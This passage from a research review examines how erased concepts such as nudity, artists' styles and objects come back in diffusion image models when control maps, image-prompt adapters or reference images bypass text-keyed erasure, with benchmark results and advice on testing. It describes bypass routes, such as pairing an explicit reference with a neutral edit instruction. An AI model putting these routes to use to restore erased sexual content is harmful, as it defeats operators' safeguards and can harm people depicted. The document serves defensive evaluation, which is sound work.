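The colour grid is an unusual control because it contains no structure. Mou and colleagues shrink the image by a factor of 64 and enlarge it again, which turns a 512 × 512 picture into an 8 × 8 grid of flat colours. The grid could supply a painter's colours but not his drawing. T2I-Adapter can combine several maps by adding their features, and Mou and colleagues show a sketch and a colour grid working together. A sketch detailed enough to include brushwork, combined with the palette, would reproduce a fair part of what people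 recognise as an artist's style. All of that would come from the reference picture, so it would be little evidence of whether the model can still produce the style without it.

### The nearest measurements

Structural maps have had little attention because erasure research concentrates on prompts. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) criticise the field for this in *M-ErasureBench*, noting that other inputs are increasingly important in editing and personalised generation and can be used to bring back erased concepts. None of the seven attacks in the VisualErase experiments uses a map.

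In the closest measured result, the half-finished pictures of Lu and colleagues brought the erased concept back in up to 62.1% of cases, with the highest rate for UCE. These pictures resemble a structural map in one respect, since the early sampling steps mostly settle the layout. Mou and colleagues found the same with T2I-Adapter. When they applied its guidance during only one third of sampling, it had little effect in the middle or last third.

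A half-finished latent also contains colour and some texture, and the original model made it in response to the concept's name, so it carries more information about the concept than a map does. I would treat the 62.1% as a rough estimate of how often a very informative map might restore objects on a UCE checkpoint, and expect most maps to do worse. That figure combines objects and art styles, so we can't tell from it which of the two a map would restore more easily.

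*Losing Control* (Lapid and Dubin, 2025) shows that features from a deliberately tampered ControlNet can make unerased Stable Diffusion models produce explicit images, but this is little evidence about what an ordinary ControlNet does to an erased model.

### Editing the copy as well

If the copy does let the erased word through, a developer could edit the copy the same way as the denoiser. This is straightforward with UCE, where the developer solves the same least-squares problem for each of the copy's seven pairs of key and value projections, using the copy's matrices in place of the denoiser's original ones.

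For methods that train the edit, such as ESD-x or MACE, the developer could take the change Δ that erasure made to a projection matrix in the denoiser and add it to the matching matrix in the copy. The copy's matrix is no longer quite the original *W*, because ControlNet's training moved it by some amount *D*. For a text vector *c* the repaired copy computes

$$(W + D + \Delta)\,c = (W + \Delta)\,c + D\,c$$

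The first term on the right is exactly what the erased denoiser computes, and *Dc* is left over from ControlNet's training. If *D* is small, the erased word should lose most of its effect in the copy. Otherwise, the developer would need to repeat the erasure training with the copy attached.

An erasing edit has been moved between related models before. *ForceForget* (2026) trained a low-rank erasing module on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and loaded it unchanged into version 1.5. On a collection of sexual prompts, version 1.5 scored 78.3 for removing nudity without the module and 99.2 with it.

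*ACE* tested a harder transfer, applying erasure trained on version 1.4 to an inpainting model, which redraws part of an existing picture. It edited 200 generated pictures of men and women with 20 prompts, some explicit and some adversarial, and counted NudeNet detections per 100 images.

| Images | Nudity detections per 100 images | Increase over the pictures before editing |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 30.0 | – |
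| Unerased inpainting model | 81.2 | 51.2 |
| With SPM | 55.5 | 25.5 |
| With *ACE* | 39.8 | 9.8 |
| With AdvUnlearn | 37.5 | 7.5 |

SPM is Lyu and colleagues' set of small erasing modules. The transferred erasures removed between half and 85% of the nudity that editing added, so an erasure can still work in a model built for a different task. The paper tested only methods that could transfer, which excludes several common ones.

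An erasure edit is less certain to work on ControlNet's copied layers than on an inpainting model. An inpainting model still predicts noise, and its cross-attention works roughly as before. The copied layers produce corrections that another network adds, so an edit designed to change a noise prediction may affect them differently. The edit could also make the control less accurate for harmless prompts, so a developer would have to measure how well the edited ControlNet follows its maps.

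A company hosting the model could more simply give the copy an empty prompt every time. Zhang and colleagues trained ControlNet with half of its captions blank, so it should work reasonably well this way, and the edited denoiser would still receive the user's prompt. Both repairs stop the copy from using the erased word, but it could still recognise a church in an edge map. They also work only if the company controls which ControlNet runs. Someone who downloads the erased checkpoint can attach the ordinary public version, whose projections have not been edited.

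## Does the same gap exist in transformer models such as Flux?

The same gap exists in Flux, at least for nudity. Newer generators replace the U-Net with a transformer, and some accept a reference image without any add-on. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing safety methods on Flux, an open model family from Black Forest Labs. Given adversarial text prompts, the methods removed 41% to 57% of the nude images. Given nude reference images made from such prompts, four of the five removed 3% or less. They did better on a second set of references, but still worse than on text.

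### Joint attention

In Stable Diffusion's U-Net, image patches read the words, and the words stay the same throughout the network. Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 instead put text tokens and image tokens in one list and let every token read every other. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uni-AdaVD*, write the keys and values as

$$K = [\,ZW_{K,I}\,;\; CW_{K,T}\,], \qquad V = [\,ZW_{V,I}\,;\; CW_{V,T}\,]$$

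where *Z* is the image tokens, *C* is the text tokens and the semicolon stacks the two lists. The queries follow the same pattern, and one softmax runs over the whole list. Words therefore read the picture too, so after the first block a text token also holds information about the image.

These equations describe a dual-stream block, which has separate projection matrices for text and image tokens. Flux has 19 of these, followed by 38 single-stream blocks in which both kinds of token pass through the same matrices. Two recent models, Z-Image and HunyuanImage-3.0, use single-stream blocks throughout.

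### What "edit the text projections" means here

In a dual-stream block, a developer can still edit *W<sub>K,T</sub>* and *W<sub>V,T</sub>* without changing the image matrices. Zhou and colleagues found that swapping the keys between a "cat" prompt and a "dog" prompt in Flux changed little, while swapping the values changed the animal. The text values are therefore a sensible target for editing, but they no longer depend only on the prompt, because the text tokens have already attended to the image tokens in earlier blocks.

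A single-stream block has no text projection to edit. If erasure adds a change Δ to a shared matrix *W*, the layer computes

$$H(W+\Delta) = HW + \begin{bmatrix} H_{\text{img}}\Delta \\ H_{\text{txt}}\Delta \end{bmatrix}$$

and the upper entry alters how the model processes every image token, whatever the prompt. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Erase*, found that this ruins the model. Fine-tuning Z-Image directly with ESD, or with a method designed for Flux, made it produce noise.

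Their solution is a gate that applies Δ only to text tokens, which deletes the upper entry. The edit is then close to text-only again, and older erasure methods run on Z-Image without collapsing. Image tokens go through the original weights, and so would a reference image that enters as image tokens.

### Erasing a concept from a transformer

Z-Erase trains a LoRA inside that gate, using ESD's target adapted to velocity, which these models predict instead of noise. A second loss term lowers attention to the concept's words, and shuffling the word order in training stops the model from relying on their position. A third term keeps the outputs for unrelated prompts close to the originals, and its weight rises when they drift too far.

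On the 4,703 prompts that Gandikota and colleagues used, Z-Erase reduced nudity detections from 649 to 161. UCE reduced them to 157, but it raised the Fréchet distance from 26.33 to 38.38, while Z-Erase raised it only to 26.46. Adversarial prompts increased the recovery rate for Z-Erase from 10.5% to as much as 42.8%. In the main paper, Jiang and colleagues describe only tests that use text.

Other methods work on different parts of the model:

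- Uni-AdaVD changes no weights. During sampling it removes the component of the text values that points towards the concept. Zhou and colleagues leave the image values alone on purpose, to protect image quality.
- Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, switch off individual neurons in a fast version of Flux. They choose the neurons by comparing the finished picture with what the original model draws from an empty prompt. A classifier still found the erased objects (guns, knives and drugs) in 43% of images, compared with 78% for ESD. A disabled neuron stays off whatever the input, so this edit could affect a reference image if the neuron also handles image tokens, though the team learned the mask from text prompts.
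- The high-level misdirection method from *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* edits only the CLIP text encoder. Plugged into Flux without retraining, it cut nudity by nearly 50%. Flux also reads the prompt through a second encoder, Google's T5, which the edit doesn't change.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Core LoRA*, report that their method works on Flux, but its design seems particularly exposed to image prompts. The edit switches itself on according to the prompt, with strength

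$$g = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1-r}{0.2}\right)$$

where *σ* is the logistic function and *r* measures how far the prompt lies from known examples of the concept. At *r* = 0.5 the edit runs at 92% strength, and at *r* = 2 it runs at 0.7%. Someone who supplied an explicit picture and typed "improve the lighting" would probably turn the erasure off. That follows from the formula, and nobody seems to have tested it.

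### How well the erasure lasts

*Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the Z-Erase group, tested whether erased concepts survive in Flux. Its attack, ReFlux, fine-tuned a small set of text-related weights in seven erased versions of the model. On 109 prompts that tend to produce nudity, these versions scored between 10% and 44% for nudity before the attack and between 72% and 99% after it. In the most resistant version, the concept had been erased by pruning neurons.

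One of the seven scored 44% before the attack, the same as unmodified Flux, so it had erased nothing measurable. For violence, the unmodified model scored 65.5% and the erased ones between 48.5% and 64.7%, which left little erasure for the attack to undo.

Van Gogh's style returned much less often, with a classifier's top guess being Van Gogh in at most 20% of images after the attack. Flux may not reproduce his style very recognizably, since Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that a classifier recognized the requested art style in only 37% of images from their unmodified version of Flux.

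ReFlux trains on example pictures of the concept, so it has the same weakness as the DreamBooth experiments on Stable Diffusion. ReFlux also found that the existing erasure methods for Flux all end up lowering the attention paid to the concept's words. This finding matters more for image prompts, because a reference image doesn't need those words.

### Three ways for a reference image to enter

Whether a reference passes through edited weights depends on where its tokens join the model.

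| Route | Weights that process the reference | Does a text-only edit act on it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Added attention branch | The add-on's own keys and values | No |
| Image tokens appended to the text tokens | Text projections, then shared ones | Yes, but the edit was fitted to words |
| Image tokens joined to the latent sequence | Image projections, then shared ones | No, unless it changes shared weights for all tokens |

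An added branch in the style of IP-Adapter would escape a text-only edit much as it does on a U-Net.

Erasure is most likely to work on a reference image when its tokens are appended to the text tokens. They then pass through *W<sub>K,T</sub>* and *W<sub>V,T</sub>*, and the Z-Erase gate would also act on them if the code counted them as text. As with the older U-Net adapters, it is unknown how much of the concept the edit would remove. An edited text encoder would not help, nor would a gate that checks only the prompt.

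FLUX.1 Kontext, the editing version of Flux, appends the reference image's tokens to the latent sequence of the image being generated and uses position labels to distinguish the two. OminiControl, an add-on for ordinary Flux, does much the same and adds a trained LoRA.

This design also puts the reference and the prompt in one softmax, so they compete for the same attention. He and Yao give OminiControl's scale as log λ added to the attention scores between the reference and the latent, which multiplies the reference's weight by λ before normalization. If a patch gives unnormalized weights of 4 to the concept's name, 4 to the reference and 2 to everything else, the reference gets 40% of the attention. If erasure then reduces the name's weight to zero, the reference's share rises to 67%. Erasure that suppresses attention to a word could therefore strengthen the effect of a matching reference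 image, but only when the prompt contains the word.

Yang, Li and colleagues measured where attention goes, averaging over ten prompts. When Flux generates from text, the text dominates for roughly the first three sampling steps, and then the image mostly attends to itself. In Kontext, the reference image dominates for most of the process and the editing instruction has a smaller role, so text-keyed erasure acts on the weaker of the two inputs.

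### The direct test

Yang, Li and colleagues tested the methods on the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev, using 854 sexual prompts from an established benchmark and 1,039 adversarial prompts of their own. They then gave Kontext, as references, unsafe images that FLUX.1-dev had generated from both sets, with editing instructions such as adding a necklace to a nude figure. They used NudeNet to count the unsafe outputs.

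EraseAnything fine-tunes Flux and suppresses attention to the concept's words, while DES alters the text embeddings. Each table cell gives the number of unsafe images and, in brackets, the change from the unedited model, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Method | Benchmark: text | Benchmark: reference | Adversarial: text | Adversarial: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 207 | 175 | 449 | 402 |
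| ESD | 48 (−77%) | 94 (−46%) | 193 (−57%) | 397 (−1%) |
| UCE | 53 (−74%) | 102 (−42%) | 239 (−47%) | 397 (−1%) |
| EraseAnything | 86 (−58%) | 97 (−45%) | 265 (−41%) | 400 (−0.5%) |
| DES | 81 (−61%) | 115 (−34%) | 242 (−46%) | 390 (−3%) |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 46 (−78%) | 69 (−61%) | 220 (−51%) | 319 (−21%) |
| UVR | 40 (−81%) | 46 (−74%) | 97 (−78%) | 151 (−62%) |

Every method did worse with a reference image than with text on both sets. Safe Latent Diffusion held up best among the existing methods, perhaps because it corrects the model's prediction at every step instead of changing how the model processes a word. UVR, the team's own method, searches for unsafe patches in the image as it forms, so it doesn't depend on whether the concept came from text or a reference image.

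Some of the weak results could also be because the existing methods don't suit Kontext, since they were designed for generation from text and Kontext is a different model. They are unlikely to be completely unsuited to it, because they removed 34% to 61% of nudity with the benchmark references. It isn't clear why they did so much worse with the adversarial references, but those pictures may have been more explicit.

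UVR's main reported result is a 77% erasure rate in editing. This rate appears to be calculated over all 207 reference pictures, including 32 for which NudeNet detected no nudity in the unedited model's output. Compared with the unedited model, UVR reduces outputs flagged for nudity by 74% on the benchmark references and 62% on the adversarial ones.

The references were also fairly mild, because Flux generated them. NudeNet found exposed genitalia in none of the unedited model's benchmark pictures and only four times in the adversarial set. A user could supply a more explicit photograph, and the table can't be used to predict what an erased Kontext would do with it.

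These results come from one group, and the comparison covers only nudity. There appear to be no similar tests of Z-Erase, Uni-AdaVD, neuron masking, the misdirection method or Gaussian Core LoRA. No one appears to have attached OminiControl or an IP-Adapter-style branch to an erased Flux model and counted how often the erased concept returned. Erased styles and faces remain untested with image input on both transformers and U-Nets.

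### What developers do about image inputs

Yang, Li and colleagues describe the pre-release safety work on the Flux models as preliminary. The near absence of genitalia in the unedited model's pictures suggests that this work, or filtering of the training data, had some effect. Kontext still carried nudity over from a reference with 175 of the 207 benchmark pictures and 402 of the 449 adversarial ones.

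Companies that host image editors can also refuse requests. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, reviewed the content policies of Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, which cover hate, violence and sexual content broadly but self-harm and political content less fully. They also sent 5,940 image-instruction pairs to four systems. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT Image refused 87.1% and 81.6% of requests with a harmful instruction. When the image was unsafe but the instruction was neutral, such as "improve the image quality", they refused only 24.2% and 22.4%.

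Sexual images were the exception. Gemini allowed 24.4% of requests involving unsafe sexual images and 65.2% of those involving safe images in that category, while GPT Image allowed 14.8% of requests involving the unsafe ones. Yang, Wu and colleagues suggest that well-developed nudity detectors explain the difference.

The fourth system shows how much of this protection sits outside the model. Alibaba's hosted version of Qwen Image Edit blocked 12% of neutral edits to unsafe images. The open-weight model behind it, which people can download, accepted all 5,940 requests when the researchers ran it on their own computers. The study recorded whether the model accepted each request, not the images it produced, so some of those images may have been harmless.

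## How should an erased model be tested with add-ons attached?

A tester should run the erased model and the original with the same prompts and random seeds. They should run each model without an add-on, with a harmless reference image, and with a reference image that shows the erased concept. They should also run a model that never learned the concept, to tell whether the erased model still retains the concept or only copies it from the reference image. No published benchmark appears to include all of these runs.

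### What current benchmarks cover

The closest benchmark is M-ErasureBench, which Weng and colleagues presented at the WACV computer-vision conference in 2026. They erased ten everyday classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using ESD, UCE and Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts. They then used an object detector to look for the erased class in 150 images per class.

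Besides text prompts, the benchmark uses two inputs made from a reference image. A learned embedding is a made-up word whose vector the tester optimises until the word evokes the reference. An inverted latent is the starting noise from which a model should redraw the reference. The tester can compute either input on the erased model itself (the white-box setting) or on the original model (the black-box setting). The table gives average recovery rates, and the latents were tested with an empty prompt.

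| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding, black-box | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding, white-box | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Inverted latent, black-box | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted latent, white-box | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

The unedited model scored 96.1% on ordinary prompts and 95.0% on adversarial ones, but Weng and colleagues don't report its scores with embeddings or latents. They also tested no model that lacked the concept. Without these comparisons, the bottom row is hard to interpret, because inversion can succeed even on an untrained network. UCE's two latent figures are almost identical, which suggests that the UCE model behaves much like the original under an empty prompt.

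Neither a learned embedding nor an inverted latent is a good substitute for an image-prompt adapter. The embedding passes through the text projections, which an adapter bypasses, and the latent is only a starting point for denoising.

No 2026 benchmark seems to have added adapters or control maps. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that runs 12 erasure methods through nine metrics, nearly all on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its three robustness tests all search for adversarial text. The planned extensions are newer versions of Stable Diffusion, measures of compute use and more concepts. The library could still be used to test add-ons, because it accepts any technique that takes prompts and returns images. Someone could package an erased model with an adapter and a fixed reference image, then run the existing metrics on it.

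### The comparisons and the arithmetic

The percentages below are invented. They give the share of images that contain the concept when the prompt names it.

| Model | No add-on | Neutral reference | Concept reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 70% | 90% |
| Erased | 4% | 4% | 72% |
| Never learned the concept | 1% | 1% | 65% |

The first column confirms that the erasure works on text. The neutral reference shows the adapter's own effect. In this example, the adapter pulls the original model away from the prompt, so the rate drops from 88% to 70%. If the erased model's rate had risen with a neutral reference, the adapter would be disturbing the erasure regardless of what the picture showed. The published SafeGen result has no neutral-reference column.

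With the concept reference, the erased model rises from 4% to 72%, while the original reaches 90%. The add-on has therefore restored

$$\frac{72-4}{90-4} = 79\%$$

of the gap. Dividing by the original's result matters because a weak add-on could score low on any model.

The model that never learned the concept reaches 65% with the same image. Only the remaining 72 − 65 = 7 points suggest retained knowledge, about a tenth of the erased model's 68-point rise. With 200 independent images per cell, the 95% margin on that difference is about 9 points either way, so the true difference could be zero. A tester would need roughly 700 images per cell for an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference. Images made from one reference also tend to succeed or fail together, so 700 images from 100 references give a more precise estimate than 700 from five.

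A model that never learned the concept is hard to obtain. Retraining on filtered data is expensive and, as seen with Stable Diffusion 2.0, doesn't fully remove a concept. An adapter made for the original generator might not work on the retrained one, and training a new adapter would add another difference between the models.

A cheaper approach would be to commission a new painting style, fine-tune one copy of the generator on it, and then erase it from that copy. The original generator would never have been trained on the style, and the same adapter should fit both versions. The adapter wouldn't have been trained on the style either, whereas IP-Adapter's 10 million training images may well have included Van Gogh's work. However, a model may store a briefly taught style differently from one it learned throughout its original training, which could make the invented style easier to erase.

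### What to vary and report

The tester should run the whole grid at several adapter scales, since the conclusion can depend heavily on the scale chosen. The tester should also repeat the grid with prompts that don't name the concept, since the name may change how both the erasure and the add-on behave. For a structural control, the tester should replace the concept reference with a map taken from a picture of the concept, and the neutral reference with a map of something unrelated.

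Tests should report recovery rates alongside image quality, fidelity to the prompt and similarity to the reference image. Otherwise, a model that produces poor images or doesn't follow its reference can be mistaken for a safe one.

It also helps to count how often the subject appears. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, ran a person detector on the output of models with nudity erased and found no person in up to 38.58% of Receler's images. Such a model's nudity rate is low partly because it often leaves people out, so the tester should report the rate among images with a person as well as the overall rate.

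### How wrong the nudity detectors are

In the VisualErase experiments, Xiang and colleagues tested their own erased model with a text-based attack. NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases, but their replacement judge found no recognisable nudity in any of them. NudeNet had flagged male torsos, armour, puppets and blurred patches. The two also disagreed on the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, which scored 94.1% on ordinary prompts with NudeNet and 35.6% with the judge.

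Their judge asks LlavaGuard, an open vision-language model for rating image safety, two questions and uses NudeNet's confidence to help decide borderline cases. On 83 images that people had labelled without knowing the source, it raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 positives. The choice of judge also changes the ranking of methods. On the text-free probe, SalUn, which updates only the weights most responsible for a concept, had the lowest recovery rate of the existing methods under NudeNet (73.7%) but tied for the highest under the LlavaGuard judge (47.5%).

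Liu and colleagues found the opposite error when they audited detectors. NudeNet detected only 50% to 57% of the nude images, though about 99% of the images it flagged were nude. Different test images could explain the two findings. The audit used training photographs and ordinary generated pictures, while VisualErase's outputs included many blurred or half-covered figures, which are much easier to mistake for nudity.

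If a detector catches a share *s* of true cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then a true rate *r* appears as

$$m = f + (s-f)\,r$$

For generated images, the audit's figures give *s* = 0.569 and imply *f* of about 0.002. The invented rates of 4%, 72% and 90% would be measured as 2.5%, 41.0% and 51.2%. The restored share is still (41.0 − 2.5)/(51.2 − 2.5) = 79%, because the detector's errors cancel in the ratio. But the 7 points of apparent memory shrink to 4, so a detector that misses cases understates retained knowledge.

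The cancellation works only if *s* and *f* are the same for every model and every scale. They probably aren't, because erasure can blur images and high adapter scales can degrade them. People therefore need to label a random sample from every cell without knowing which model made each image.

Detector results can also depend on the base model. On adversarial prompts, NudeNet flagged 67.90% of images from the unerased FLUX.1-dev, while LlavaGuard rated 11.50% of them unsafe. The *TEA* paper suggests that Flux's higher resolution and realistic skin may make a body-part detector like NudeNet more likely to flag images. The Flux Kontext comparison also used NudeNet, so its counts of unsafe images may be too high.

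Papers use different confidence thresholds when counting NudeNet detections. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts detections above 0.45, *GEM* (2026) uses 0.6, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 to offset false alarms.

Some papers also count body parts that few people would call nudity. *ScaleErasure* (2026), which tests erasure on an autoregressive generator, reports 1,042 detections for the unerased model, of which 485 are armpits and 195 are bellies. UCE lowered the total by 38%, to 646, but detections of female breasts, genitals, buttocks and anuses rose from 303 to 345, so UCE made the model slightly worse by a stricter definition. Papers that test add-ons should report the counts for each body part so that readers can apply their own definition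 of nudity.

### Styles, objects and faces

The VisualErase experiments count Van Gogh's style as present only if it is the classifier's first guess among 129 styles. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* counts it if it is anywhere in the top ten. Random guessing would pass the top-ten test about 8% of the time and the first-guess test less than 1%. Liu and colleagues found that the widely used style classifier did well on paintings like those it was trained on but missed many examples among other web images and generated pictures.

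With a reference image, the classifier may also respond to the subject rather than the style, for example if the reference is one of Van Gogh's wheat fields and the output is another wheat field. Prompts that ask for a scene he never painted would reduce that risk.

Objects are easier, but the standard object classifier still makes mistakes. In the same audit, it was almost always right when it reported a parachute or a church in a generated image, but it missed 30% of the parachutes and 24% of the churches. It can also produce false positives. Xiang and colleagues saw it label fishing scenes and generic fish as tench, and they gave no recovery rates for that concept.

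Face tests usually rely on a celebrity detector, whose false matches inflated some of VisualErase's results. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* instead uses a vision-language model to name the person. Both methods work only for famous people. For a private or synthetic person, the tester has to compare the output with photographs using a face-recognition network. This network should differ from the one inside the face adapter, or the same network will both guide the output and score it. The comparison photograph should also differ from the reference, or a near-copy of the reference will count as a recovered identity.

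### Running explicit tests safely

A team can check most of the test design without explicit images. An erased church or an invented painting style uses the same routes through the model, so the team can settle seeds, scales and sample sizes on harmless concepts first. Measuring the nudity rate still requires a nudity test, because the balance between what the model retains and what it copies from the input image probably differs between concepts.

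Before generating any images, testers should remove every prompt that mentions or suggests a child and every reference image in which the person's age is in doubt. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) lists minors, along with nudity and sexual acts, among the themes of the 4,703 standard test prompts. Sexual images of children are illegal in many countries even when a machine generated them.

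Reference images should show synthetic adults, or adults who have agreed to this particular use. Nobody should combine a real person's face with an explicit reference, even to test whether it works. Testers can check identity and nudity separately, using clothed pictures for identity and synthetic adults for nudity.

Explicit files should stay on the team's own machines, so they should not be sent to a commercial model for judging. Xiang and colleagues edited their nude source images with a locally hosted model rather than uploading them to a proprietary image service or trying to bypass its safeguards. They covered explicit areas in their figures with black masks.

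*GEM* censors its figures automatically, with a detector threshold of 0.2 instead of the 0.6 it uses for scoring. The lower threshold hides some harmless patches, but this is a minor drawback. NudeNet misses many nude images, so a person should still check every figure before publication.

A team can release its code, harmless references, scores and human labels without releasing the explicit images. Xiang and colleagues plan to share their training pairs only where licences and safety requirements allow it. Researchers who need the restricted files to check a result could apply for access. The team can delete the remaining outputs once it has scored and audited them.

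## Which defences hold with an add-on attached?

SAFREE and an adversarially trained image encoder both reduce nudity substantially with IP-Adapter attached, but Chen and colleagues tested this only with disguised reference images. Both defences are separate from the erased weights, so anyone who downloads the model can leave them out. Two newer erasure methods, which train on pictures, change the weights themselves, but their published tests don't include an image-prompt adapter or a control map.

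### SAFREE under IP-Adapter

SAFREE has two filters, but only the one on the latent can act on what the adapter adds. To see how much that helps, Chen and colleagues attached the global adapter to SDXL and reused the disguised paintings. They considered three other sampling-time methods but found no code for them that supported the adapter.

Each rate cell below gives the nudity rate, then the unsafe rate, in per cent. The last column gives the CLIP similarity between SAFREE's outputs and an untouched reference painting.

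| Adapter scale | No defence | SAFREE | Similarity to a harmless reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.3 / 1.6 | 1.3 / 0.0 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 29.8 / 41.8 | 2.6 / 2.7 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 57.3 / 79.9 | 13.1 / 34.9 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 54.1 / 85.1 | 22.5 / 63.8 | 0.81 |

Chen and colleagues report that SAFREE cut nudity by around 34% and unsafe images by 21% at full scale. These are percentage points, and the first is slightly too high. The nudity rate fell by 31.6 points and the unsafe rate by 21.3. The 34% figure may come from comparing SAFREE's 22.5% nudity rate with the undefended model's peak of 57.3%, a gap of 34.8 points. In relative terms, SAFREE removed 58% of the nudity and 25% of the unsafe images at full scale.

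SAFREE did much better at a scale of 0.5, where it removed more than 90% of both. A company that hosts the model could therefore run SAFREE and cap the scale at 0.5. The cap would weaken the influence of every reference, with similarity to a harmless painting falling from 0.81 to 0.70. It would probably help less against an openly explicit picture, since on undefended SDXL at that scale the explicit picture produced nudity more than twice as often as the disguised paintings did.

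The latent filter presumably provided most of the protection, because the text prompts were harmless and left the prompt filter little to remove. That would also explain why the protection weakens as the scale increases, since the adapter then adds more of the concept than the latent filter removes.

### A more robust image encoder

FARE trains CLIP's image encoder to be less sensitive to small pixel changes. Chen and colleagues used it to fine-tune the encoder shared by several versions of IP-Adapter, then swapped in the new encoder without retraining the adapters. They trained it against changes of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255 and tested it against up to 8. The table shows the highest rates they found with disguised references, first with the original encoder and then with FARE.

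| System | Nudity rate | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, grid adapter | 82.2% → 9.3% | 94.8% → 33.8% |
| SDXL, grid adapter | 58.8% → 4.3% | 95.8% → 26.9% |
| IDM-VTON, virtual try-on | 56.2% → 1.2% | 83.3% → 7.8% |

For the global adapter, Chen and colleagues plot the results but give no table. They report that the rates barely changed with the adapter scale, and that FARE balanced safety and fidelity about as well as ESD-u and better than Safe Latent Diffusion.

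The gains differ between adapters partly because FARE directly trains only CLIP's global vector, which the grid adapter doesn't use. The grid adapter still benefited, so Chen and colleagues conclude that FARE makes the whole encoder more robust.

FARE worked less well on faces. With a grid adapter made for faces, it stopped disguised photographs from producing the hidden face, but it also made the adapter worse at copying faces from ordinary photographs. The face-similarity score between the output and a harmless reference fell from 0.41 to 0.29 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.35 to 0.19 on SDXL. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because ImageNet, which they used for fine-tuning, contains too few faces.

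The FARE tests on faces don't cover the mixed adapter, whose face-recognition network FARE leaves unchanged. On undefended Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, disguises aimed at the face-recognition network worked far better than those aimed at CLIP, so replacing only the CLIP encoder would probably leave the mixed adapter vulnerable.

FARE also increases the share of images that the safety checker flags when the source paintings are harmless and untouched. At full scale on Stable Diffusion 1.5, that share rose from 7.0% to 12.5%. On SDXL, it rose from 3.6% to 7.3%. But someone who unknowingly uploads a disguised painting gets something closer to the picture they wanted. The outputs scored 0.66 and 0.64 for similarity to the original painting on the two grid adapters, compared with 0.53 for SAFREE with the global adapter.

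FARE does little against a user who openly uploads forbidden content, because it is designed to make the encoder's interpretation of an image match a person's, and an explicit photograph should still be encoded as explicit. The closest test used a comic character's undisguised face as the reference. FARE lowered the output's similarity to that face from 0.58 to 0.31 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.50 to 0.27 on SDXL, without any edit aimed at the character. Similarity fell by a comparable amount for harmless faces, so this looks like a general loss of fidelity.

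### Erasure methods that train on pictures

The text-keyed methods are not trained to recognise a concept supplied as an image. Two newer methods do train on images, but in different ways.

**Co-Erasing**, by Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, extends ESD. Before training, the unedited model generates pictures of the concept, 200 for nudity and 50 for Van Gogh. During training, IP-Adapter's pretrained image branch feeds one of them to the denoiser beside the concept's name. The denoiser learns to match

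$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon(z_t, c_{\text{text}}, c_{\text{img}}) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)]$$

which is ESD's target with an image condition added. The team discards the image branch after training.

A picture of a church also contains trees and sky, so the team filters the image features with the word "church":

$$c_{\text{img}} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{E_{\text{img}}(X)\,E_{\text{txt}}(Y)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)E_{\text{txt}}(Y)$$

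*X* is the picture, *Y* is the word, and the *E* terms are the image and text encoders. The filter protects unrelated content, but it also limits what the denoiser learns about pictures because, as written, each refined token is a weighted average of the word's own text vectors. An ordinary IP-Adapter supplies image tokens without this filter, so the denoiser never trains on the kind of input a user's reference image would produce.

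Co-Erasing works well against text-based attacks, but Li, Xu and colleagues did not test it with an image-prompt adapter or a structural control. They tested ordinary prompts, three kinds of adversarial prompt, and learned embeddings, which come from pictures but enter through the text pathway. On nudity, Co-Erasing cut the recovery rate from ESD's 76.05% to 16.96% under optimised prompts, and from 74.58% to 19.33% under learned embeddings. The Fréchet distance rose only slightly, from 18.18 to 18.77.

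Their comparison of training pictures also gives reason for caution. When they used real explicit photographs instead of the model's own pictures, the recovery rate under optimised prompts doubled to 33.90%, and the Fréchet distance rose to 23.89. The model evidently responds differently to the two kinds of picture, and a user's reference image may well be a real photograph.

The team also combined its idea with Safe Latent Diffusion, using IP-Adapter image embeddings as well as words to describe the unwanted concept. On the 4,703 standard prompts, NudeNet's detections fell from 125 to 22, while the Fréchet distance rose from 20.17 to 21.15. This version keeps the image signal during sampling, so it could steer away from the kind of features that a forbidden reference image adds. The test used only text prompts, so the defence's effect against a reference image is unknown.

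**TICoE** comes from Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*. Instead of a single name, the method uses a bank of phrases written by a language model, such as "gothic church" and "ancient stone church". Each training step mixes their embeddings:

$$e_c = \sum_{i} w_i e_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The random weights keep the mixture between known phrases, so the model learns to suppress wordings that lie between the listed ones.

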